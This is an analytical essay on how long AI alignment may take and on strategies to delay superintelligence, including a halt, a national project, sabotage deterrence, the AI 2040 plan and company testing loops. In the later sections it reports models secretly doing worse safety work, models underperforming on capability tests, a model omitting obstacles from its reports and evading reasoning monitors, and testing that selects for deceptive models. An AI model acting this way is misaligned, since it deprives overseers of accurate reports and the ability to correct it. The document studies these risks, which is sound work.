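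Kokotajlo thinks Chinese AI progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, a Chinese developer might catch up with a paused American leader within months but need far longer to build something much more capable. A short American lead would then be less of an obstacle to pausing than it seems.

Nobody has made a deal to slow AI, so estimates of how long one would last draw on past arms control agreements. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also cheat by hiding chips, but the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

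That estimate depends heavily on how fast the hidden project improves its algorithms. With 1.5% of the chips, it would need algorithms about 67 times more efficient to match what all the chips can do now. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, that would take less than four years. It would take a decade if the algorithms improved by a factor of only about 1.5 each year. A small secret project might well be that slow, since it would have few chips for experiments. But Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish their AI research, and a hidden project could read it. He still expects the open projects to stay ahead.

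Even if nobody cheated on a deal to limit AI development, better chips and algorithms would eventually make it possible to train a dangerous AI on a computer of the size a university might own, and inspectors couldn't find every such machine. Astral Codex Ten concludes that governments should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

### A race between required and available time

In the simplest model, alignment succeeds if it takes less time than is available. Nobody knows how long it will take, so the model needs a probability distribution for the time required. A lognormal distribution is convenient because it allows for a small chance that the work takes many times longer than expected. If the median is 8 years and the natural logarithm of the required time has a standard deviation of 1, there is about a two-in-three chance that the work takes between 3 and 22 years.

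The chance of success is Φ(ln(*sT*/*m*)), where *m* is the median, *T* is the number of years available, *s* is the speed of research compared with today, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The results below illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of the real odds.

| Situation | Median of 1 year | Median of 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years available | 76% | 8% |
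| 2 years available, research twice as fast | 92% | 24% |
| 12 years available | 99% | 66% |

If the median is one year, success is already fairly likely, and doubling the speed of research removes most of the remaining risk. If the median is eight years, doubling the speed still leaves a 76% chance of failure, and a long delay reduces the risk far more. Someone who considers the two medians equally likely would put the chance of success at 42% with two years, 58% with research at double speed and 83% with ten extra years.

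In this model, speeding up research and delaying AI are interchangeable, but the same speedup replaces a longer delay when more time is available. With two years available, doubling the speed of research is equivalent to adding two years, and research would have to go six times as fast to match a ten-year delay. With ten years available, doubling the speed would be enough to match it. Tools that help alignment researchers work faster are therefore more useful if governments also slow AI down.

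If the median estimate for solving alignment is 100 years, even twelve years gives only a 2% chance of solving it. A temporary delay would then be almost useless unless people used it to arrange a lasting halt.

Kokotajlo's remarks to Rodriguez and Cox put him closer to the eight-year column, or beyond it. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed would finish in a few years.

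The model also omits the harm of leaving people exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. Astral Codex Ten therefore argues for waiting decades at most, not centuries. If alignment is easy, the benefit of a long delay may be too small to justify it.

### Where the model goes wrong

Some steps in alignment research can't be sped up, and treating the research as a single quantity hides them. Suppose alignment would take ten years, and four of those years go to steps like watching how trained systems behave over long periods or getting rival companies to adopt a method. If AI did everything else ten times as fast, the work would still take 4.6 years, only slightly less than half the original time.

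The model also gives every year equal weight, though late work may be worth much more. Researchers near the end can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and they have better AI to help them. If that AI makes alignment research ten times as fast, one extra month then is worth ten months today. This is a good reason for a leader to save its short lead for takeoff instead of pausing now.

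Saving work for later is risky, however, because a company may no longer know by then whether its AI researchers are doing honest work. Astra had already been secretly doing worse work on some safety research by November 2026. OpenAI expects today's main ways of auditing alignment to work less well as pretraining loss falls further. Some early work therefore has to go into making the later work trustworthy.

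The time required can also change. Kokotajlo expects developers to change architectures and training methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to stop and redo a training run each time they find a problem. He also thinks safety measures may slow training, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. If so, development at top speed would be unsafe no matter how much developers prepared.

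The most serious problem is that the model assumes everyone can see when the work is done. A misaligned AI that hides its goals may convince its developers that they have succeeded, and they may then stop after two of their twelve years. Extra time raises the odds by as much as the table suggests only if developers have tests good enough to detect that the work is unfinished.

### Three strategies on a grid

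In December 2024, Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Katzke compared whole strategies on a grid. One axis was alignment difficulty, using Martin's ten levels. The other was the time until AI can fully substitute for a human remote worker on any task of economic or scientific importance, a point that could come well before superintelligence.

Researchers have compared a global moratorium with two other strategies. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI and help trustworthy developers stay ahead, and several aligned systems then protect the world against dangerous ones. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over or closely directs its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first.

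| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

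Cooperative development needs time because governments have to write rules, and hospitals, companies and armies have to adopt defensive technology. Of the three strategies, it concentrates power least, and governments can switch from it to either of the others. Martin and his co-authors preferred it when more than twenty years were available, even if alignment was very hard, because researchers might make a breakthrough in that time.

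Strategic advantage becomes more attractive when time is short and alignment is manageable. A single project can keep dangerous models out of circulation and decide for itself how much to spend on safety. But it is a single point of failure, and it would probably start or worsen an arms race that countries would find hard to leave.

When alignment is very hard, winning that race doesn't help, because the winner can't control what it builds, so the remaining option is a moratorium. Martin and his co-authors also preferred a moratorium when timelines are extremely short, even if alignment is fairly easy, because misuse, social upheaval and war would still be hard to prevent in so little time.

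They assumed that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies, so the grid shows how difficulty and time should shift a preference, not which strategy is best overall. Someone who thinks strategic advantage would probably lead to war should favor it less in every cell. They also treated all three strategies as possible, although they judged cooperative development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest.

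If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the world is now in the left-hand column, where cooperative development is no longer an option. The choice between the other two routes depends mostly on how hard alignment is, but the length of the lead, which isn't on the grid, also matters a great deal. Merging the leading American companies might extend the lead somewhat, because they would no longer have to race one another. Unless the merger extended the lead by years, strategic advantage would suit only the easier end of the difficulty scale.

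A reader objected that the grid is misleading for anyone who doesn't know which cell they are in. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favor a moratorium, because misalignment could kill everyone, whereas a successful moratorium mainly delays the benefits of AI. Martin and his co-authors accepted that averaging over the uncertainty would favor a moratorium more than their grid does. They replied that a moratorium might also fail, and that careful developers who had stopped could then lose their lead to reckless ones.

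Some invented numbers show how both points can be right. Suppose that strategic advantage carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 90% risk if it is hard. A moratorium that holds carries a 5% risk either way, but one that collapses carries a 30% risk if alignment is easy and 95% if it is hard. If alignment is certainly easy, a moratorium is safer only if it has more than an 80% chance of holding. If there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, the moratorium needs only about a 45% chance of holding. Uncertainty about how hard alignment is therefore makes a moratorium much more attractive, unless it is almost certain to collapse.

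### Which timelines to plan for

The value of preparing for a date is the probability of that date multiplied by how much extra work would help if the date turned out to be right. A less likely date can therefore deserve more effort than the most likely one if work would help more in that case.

Before AI timelines became short, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) whether a year of work is worth more now or closer to the danger. Later work is usually better aimed, because people know more about the threat. But some early work, such as setting a new field's direction, improving one's own skills and bringing in more people, has lasting benefits. Ord's reasoning supports building up a field while the danger is distant and leaving much of the narrowly targeted work until the danger is near.

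Someone who begins five years of research training in late 2026 will finish in late 2031, which is too late if superintelligence arrives in 2030. For people who take that date seriously, following Ord's advice now means doing the targeted work he would have left for later.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people were probably putting too little effort into scenarios in which AI comes soon, even if those scenarios were unlikely. One person's contribution now will matter less if AI comes late, because many more people will have time to work on the problem, whereas only those already working on it can help if AI comes early.

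Suppose each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. The value of one extra person-year is then inversely proportional to the total. If people will have done 3,000 person-years of work by an early date and 30,000 by a late one, an extra person-year is worth ten times as much in the early case. Preparing for the early date is therefore better if it has more than about a 9% chance of being right.

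Cotton-Barratt's argument fails if the early date leaves too little time for the work to matter. In the race model with a median of eight years, doubling the speed of research raises the chance of success by less than 2 percentage points if only six months are available, but by 27 points if five years are. To justify the same effort, the six-month scenario would have to be about 17 times as likely as the five-year one. The argument is therefore strongest for dates that are early but still leave time for useful work, and 2030 may be such a date.

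A researcher who can't affect when superintelligence arrives can reasonably treat the date as fixed, but a government can change it. In the eight-year column of the race model, moving superintelligence from two years away to twelve does much more good than doubling the speed of alignment research.

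## Routes that depend on governments

Governments can delay superintelligence in ways that researchers can't, though they could also speed it up or go to war over it. Barnett and Scher describe four courses governments might take and rate how much each would expose the world to four kinds of catastrophe.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
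| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two researchers at MIRI, which had already been seeking a halt for more than a year. Readers who think alignment is fairly easy will want to lower the ratings for loss of control. But even without that column, no other scenario is rated better than the halt on any remaining risk. A case against the halt therefore has to rest on what the table leaves out, such as whether governments could achieve one and what people would lose by waiting.

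### An off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher distinguish the ability to stop AI development (the off switch) from the decision to stop it (a halt). The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments monitor dangerous AI projects and shut them down. A halt is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, possibly lasting decades, until developers have good reason to believe they can continue without risking catastrophe. A government that doubts it will ever need a halt might still want the off switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism.

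MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, current as of April 2026, explains how governments might use the switch. If they recognized an AI accident as a warning, they might pause briefly to negotiate a lasting moratorium. They might also act without a warning, since none may come. Companies could keep using narrow AI in biology and medicine. To enforce the moratorium, governments would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of algorithms that make training much cheaper, and steer leading researchers toward safer work.

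*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes terms for such a moratorium. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous research, while people keep the AI applications they already have.

A halt can last only while chips are hard to make and easy to locate. MIRI thinks chip controls are promising now because the supply chain is brittle, but would be much less promising if the industry expanded first. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy, because people would still need to learn how to build AI safely. They still consider it the only one of the four scenarios without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

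The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 could have been the kind of warning MIRI has in mind, but by December no government had halted frontier development in response. A halt will require a worse warning or governments that are more prepared to act on one.

### Light-touch regulation

Under light-touch regulation, companies make the main decisions and governments mostly leave them alone. MIRI considered this close to the situation in April 2026. It is the easiest course, brings economic benefits soonest, and provokes other countries less than a national project would. For it to end well, competing companies would have to align their systems without being forced to, and defenders would have to keep up with whatever people did with openly released models.

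Barnett and Scher call light-touch regulation extremely unsafe. They have also seen no credible account of how it could last, because they expect governments to want more control once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. If they are right, governments will move from light-touch regulation to one of the other scenarios. Governments could prepare now by learning more about what companies are building and helping them protect their models from theft. People who expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as institutions can change, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do, have less reason to abandon light-touch regulation.

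### The case for a national lead

In a national project, the US government directs AI development, possibly through a single program like the Manhattan Project. The government keeps chips and research secrets inside the country and tries to reach superintelligence first. Barnett and Scher base this scenario on ideas from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei. The scenario is a version of the strategic advantage strategy, in which one project controls dangerous models and decides how much of its lead to use for safety work.

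*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated about a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, so they thought a private company was more likely to build it first.

The project would have to stay ahead, prevent theft, avoid war, align its AI, turn that AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, and then not abuse its power. MIRI points out that even measuring the lead would be hard, because models may deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a project that used the existing supply chain could also end up with Chinese back doors inside its data centers. Taiwan does most of the chip fabrication and packaging, and moving production to the United States would take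 years, which may be too long if superintelligence is due in 2030.

MIRI also objects that the AI systems would end up with the power, but this follows only if alignment is hard. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Gideon Futerman and Corin Katzke, a co-author of the three-strategy grid, makes an argument that should trouble even people who think alignment is manageable. It starts from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational enough to know it. But a rival that holds those beliefs has a strong reason to attack before the Americans finish. The Americans, in turn, have a strong reason to hurry and neglect safety. If they succeed, their government gains power that citizens and courts may be unable to check.

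Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 4, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 5, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner may lose control of its AI, the country does better by holding back whenever its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too, which is a trust dilemma. In that case, inspections can change a country's decision just by making it more confident that its rival will hold back.

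A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by going a little above it. This objection is good for small violations, since slightly stronger AI is only slightly more dangerous. The trust dilemma describes a leap to superintelligence better than it describes everyday compliance with a limit. Two governments that fear AI would therefore still need to inspect each other.

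### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also restrain one another without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, the others would sabotage its project with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centers. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the major powers were already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

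This works only if states can see what their rivals are doing and are able to disrupt it. Barnett and Scher note that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and interfere. They think projects are probably highly visible and easy to sabotage as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

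Rivals also have to agree on what calls for an attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, contrasts this problem with nuclear deterrence, where radar shows when missiles are in the air and each side knows that the other can see them. The evidence that an AI takeoff had begun might be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. The critique is about a treaty with inspectors, so agreement would be harder in a standoff without them.

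Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the stability of the arrangement as uncertain. MIRI adds that countries might stop seeking military dominance but still build advanced AI for profit, and could lose control of it. It also suggests that states could agree to monitor each other's projects and limit their infrastructure, as countries limited warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Sabotage may therefore be most useful as a threat that gets governments to negotiate. The same threat supports Katzke and Futerman's point that a national project invites attack.

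### *AI 2040*, step by step

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan for a negotiated slowdown. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners.

The scenario presents five options in order of speed, which Kokotajlo explained in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. Under its Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, they slow down by a few months but keep their lead over China, which he put at about six months. Plan B adds measures to slow China against its will, ranging from strict export controls to military strikes. Plan A is the negotiated slowdown that the project recommends, and Plan S is a full shutdown. Plan A has six main steps:

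1. **The deal.** AI dominates the US presidential election of 2028, and the winner proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts.
2. **Control of chips.** Both governments let chipmakers sell only to licensed customers. They use sales records to trace the chips that already exist, and expect to find 98.5% of them.
3. **Audited data centers.** The chips go to sites that inspectors from both countries can visit. Companies publish everything they do in the centers where they train models. The centers that serve customers stay private, but slow connections between their chips make training there very inefficient.
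4. **A shared ceiling.** From the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI up to a limit that the two countries raise together.
5. **A long pause.** In the mid-2030s, development stops near the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment.
6. **Handoff.** Around 2040, once governments are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. People continue to run everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

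The last step would hand final authority to AI, which many people would not count as winning.

The monitoring devices don't exist yet, but Astral Codex Ten estimates that engineers could have them ready in one to two years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the devices would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

During the pause, safety depends on containing the AIs, because nobody can yet be sure they are aligned. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. Guards would search everyone who enters or leaves, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behavior. According to Astral Codex Ten, none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the AIs must stay below that level.

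Several readers doubted that people could keep control of millions of such AIs for years. Kokotajlo answered that if AIs as capable as top experts could not be contained, governments should pause at whatever lower level they could contain. The rule is sensible, but governments would have to identify that level before AI development passed it.

Even during the slowdown, the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" pays each American $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. It is meant to make up for lost wages, and it would also give voters a reason to support the deal.

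That growth would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a hundred times as much computing power might make AI research about ten times as fast, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about five weeks. The plan could give the United States and China kill switches to destroy each other's new data centers if the deal failed. Alternatively, the United States could build its centers in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

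### How often the plan would work

The AI Futures Project gives a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. The chance that neither happens is therefore between 40% and 50%, depending on how much the two failures overlap.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. The project puts the chance that the world adopts Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%. Together these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

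If half of all deals fail but only 15% end in catastrophe, at least 70% of the failures must avoid catastrophe. Yet Kokotajlo thinks that under present racing conditions people would more likely than not lose control of AI. His figures make sense only if a broken deal would leave the world much safer than it is now, because researchers had made progress on alignment and the new data centers had actually been destroyed. If the kill switches didn't work, the chance of catastrophe would be far higher than 15%.

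The covert-project estimate is also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that the analysis still needs a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Sales records would not lead inspectors to smuggled chips, so China might already have enough hard-to-trace chips for the scenario's covert project, which uses the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s.

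The smuggled chips may matter less by the 2030s. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that such chips mostly break after about five years of use, and a covert project would have trouble replacing them. The AI Futures Project also expects the world to have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by the start of 2029, so 660,000 would be 0.3% of the total. But smuggling probably did not end in 2025, and inspectors would also have to account for chips smuggled later.

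### Whether both countries would sign

In the scenario, China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. The critic who asked whether *AI 2040* is really a deal doubts that China will see itself as losing. American models may be about eight months ahead, but China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. A confident, rising power may not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history. The AI Futures Project replied that whichever country falls behind will have more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States might want one more.

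That reply shows why somebody would want a deal, but both sides still need terms they can accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal preserved the American lead, China would see it as containment. This is a serious obstacle because inspections can show whether a country is keeping a promise but can't give it a reason to make one. The two governments might still reach a deal if both came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

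Another reader pointed out that Plan A might benefit China but not its rulers. It would make ordinary citizens much richer but reduce the power of the small group that decides whether to sign. A defender of the plan answered that these leaders would be in greater danger of losing power, or even their lives, if the United States won the race. That danger gives them a reason to sign only if they believe superintelligence is close, and the defender thought they still regarded AI as an ordinary economic and military technology.

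Even after signing, the countries would have no agreed way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the president calls Xi Jinping and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The project replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better proposals. The project is right that transparency would help by itself, but governments would be reluctant to let a rival destroy much of their economy before they knew how they would resolve disagreements.

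The critic also worries about surveillance, because governments would have physical access to the computers that run nearly everyone's AI. Under the proposed limits, only a small share of this computing power could serve customers without keeping records. The project says the plan would still work if that share were much larger.

In the scenario, little important regulation happens before the deal. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about that order, and told Lawfare that strong domestic rules are probably easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought American politics might go further, with candidates competing to be toughest on AI companies until one promised to take them over. A government with that much control could negotiate more easily, but it would also be well placed to start a national project.

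Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the plan while the project was writing it, objected to what he called its "selective optimism". He found it hard to tell which parts people should aim for and which the project had included for realism. He also wanted a slower handoff, doubted that AI would transform the economy so quickly, and expected disruptions other than a race with China.

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, made a similar complaint, citing Ngo. He argued that a detailed story that mixes predictions with recommendations can seem more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project agreed that events would never follow the plan exactly and said the value lay in the planning. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan as written but thinks it deserves serious work.

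Ngo's criticism matters most for the assumption that governments act wisely. In the scenario, they ban the right research and pause at the right level. If that is only a hope, the estimated 15% chance of catastrophe applies to unusually wise governments.

### A slowdown or a full shutdown

The project prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because a shutdown would probably break down eventually. If an agreement has a 50% chance of failing within ten years and the risk is the same every year, it has an 18% chance of lasting 25 years and a 3% chance of lasting 50. Such an agreement might last long enough for Plan A, but probably not long enough for anyone who wants to wait a generation.

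A shutdown could be more or less durable than that. Countries would have more reason to leave because they would be giving up the wealth that Plan A promises. But violations would be easier to recognize, since inspectors would not have to decide which frontier research was safe.

One reader proposed making a collapse less dangerous by destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that equip those factories. The reader guessed that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again, which would give them time to negotiate another deal. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried most that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little if everyone had advanced AI, could give its owner a great advantage if nobody else did.

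Physical controls have another advantage over Plan A, which relies partly on regulators to slow the improvement of algorithms. Governments have more experience controlling factories than ideas. The same reader imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a promising method. A small American agency would spend months finding out what happened, and by then companies elsewhere would have copied the method. The reader doubted such agencies could slow progress by more than a factor of two. These limits are a good reason to keep the supply of chips low even under Plan A. One participant in the discussion thought heavy restrictions on computing power could by themselves provide 15 to 30 more years.

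Under Plan A, AIs at the level of top experts do most of the alignment research, whereas under a shutdown people would have to do it with little help from advanced AI and would probably need much longer. Supporters of a long shutdown hope that humanity would be better prepared by the end. One reader hoped that in a hundred years the United States and China would be as friendly as France and Germany are now.

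Others would use the time to enhance human intelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want to. Some readers thought genetically selecting or engineering embryos could produce much more intelligent people, perhaps within a couple of decades. Kokotajlo, however, thought raising the intelligence of a whole population would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. He pointed out that many of the people racing to build it are already very intelligent.

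The choice between Plan A and a shutdown depends largely on whether AI near the top human level would do honest alignment research. If it would, billions of AI researchers could achieve more in ten years than people could in a century. If it would secretly do bad work, as Astra has on some safety tasks, most of Plan A's time could pass before anyone noticed, and a shutdown would be safer. Governments could start with the same chip controls and inspections in either case and decide later how much AI research to allow.

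### Steps taken in 2026

By August 2026, about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate a slowdown internationally. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which encouraged him because it meant they were open to something other than a race. In September, Amodei also called for AI development to slow. But METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which shows how little such calls change while companies are still competing.

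The White House chose voluntary commitments, and companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29 (Arnold & Porter, "What's In A Name?", November 2026). Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could give the government some of the information it would need for an off switch, but the accord doesn't give it legal power to stop a project.

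On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, much like the shared ceiling in *AI 2040*. OpenAI suggested using perplexity to measure capability.

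Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on December 4 by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that companies could easily game a limit on perplexity, and that such a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. The two companies therefore seem closer to agreeing on the idea of a limit than on how to measure it. Without an agreed measure, nobody could verify compliance, and neither proposal binds the companies' Chinese competitors.

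By early December, Congress had three major proposals to consider, and none had become law. According to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement would not be enough if the danger came from a model that a company used internally to automate its own research.

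The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a domestic off switch. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not start until mid-2028, about six months before Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

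## Routes inside the AI companies

An AI company can act without waiting for Congress or a deal with China by trying to keep today's alignment methods working until its AI is good enough to do the remaining alignment research. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the general approach "AI for AI safety".

Companies have begun to hand research over to AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. It also covers all of the company's AI research, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude leads.

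An early description of this route is Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He imagined a company called Magma that could build transformative AI within a year and would then have six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy it. Magma may cause a catastrophe if it deploys a misaligned system, but a less careful company may cause one if Magma holds back. Karnofsky therefore thought Magma should aim for AI safe enough to help with both dangers by doing alignment research that Magma can share with competitors, fixing security flaws before misaligned AI exploits them, and helping governments detect dangerous projects.

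### From a human-level model to handoff

The route starts with a model that is about as capable as human experts and can do useful research that people can still roughly follow. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, called this stage "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework" in a 2024 checklist of what a company like his would have to do. Before then, the company has to stay close to the frontier, largely solve alignment for these early models, and build safeguards that would work even if a model were trying to cause serious harm. Bowman thinks alignment can be imperfect at this stage because people won't yet trust AI with the most important decisions and will probably catch bad behavior before it becomes a global catastrophe.

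The company also has to show other people that the model is safe. Bowman wants it to write a "safety case", which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest such argument is that the system isn't capable of causing one. A model that can do the work of an alignment researcher may be too capable for that argument, so the company would have to rely on its safeguards or on evidence that the model is trustworthy.

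The next step is testing and correction. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares this step to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it in many ways. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. They continue to monitor the model after release and repeat the process if new signs appear. If they keep failing in the same way, they should change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

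Anthropic is betting that this loop will end after fairly few attempts, and that a model with no remaining warning signs will very probably be aligned. It considers no single test reliable enough, but expects about half a dozen good ones to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in a model near human level.

Repeated testing can also select for models that are good at passing tests. Suppose each attempt has a probability *a* of producing an aligned model, which always passes, and a misaligned model passes with probability *e*. The first model to pass is then misaligned with probability (1 − *a*)*e*/(*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*). With *e* at 1%, this is about 1% if half of all attempts produce aligned models, but 50% if only one attempt in a hundred does. A developer whose model passes on the second attempt has much more reason to trust it than one who needed fifty attempts. Anthropic thinks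 a developer with excellent tests of many kinds might repeat the loop thousands of times, while one with only two or three tests could go wrong after a few repetitions.

OpenAI's recent releases show the loop in practice. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it after tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and at accurately reporting what it had done. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors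 that read its reasoning. Those last two changes could come from greater capability or from testing that selected for models that pass.

Mowshowitz had described this danger in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, after OpenAI temporarily took a misbehaving internal model offline to build new safeguards. He argued that repeated testing can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that a company is sitting on a "time bomb" if it only patches each new symptom.

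Once a model passes, many copies of it can do research under supervision. Karnofsky would have AI systems check one another, with some looking for deception in others' work, and have people settle disagreements. Magma would vary the systems' abilities, incentives and information to make collusion harder. It would also examine a random sample of finished work with perhaps 100 times the usual effort.

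AI systems that people had reason to trust would then help align slightly more capable ones, which would help align the next. Karnofsky warns that each round brings a new risk that supervision will fail. If each round has an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through ten rounds is only about 60%. At 99% per round, it is about 90%. He therefore hopes that the AI systems will eventually find a way to build successors that remain safe without constant checks and balances.

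The last step is handoff, when people let AI systems continue alignment research on their own and perhaps make wider decisions. Bowman's checklist has no tasks for the period after AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks a company must have solved the core problems of alignment by then, because events will move too fast for the company to recover from major mistakes. He hopes institutions with democratic legitimacy will make the most important remaining decisions.

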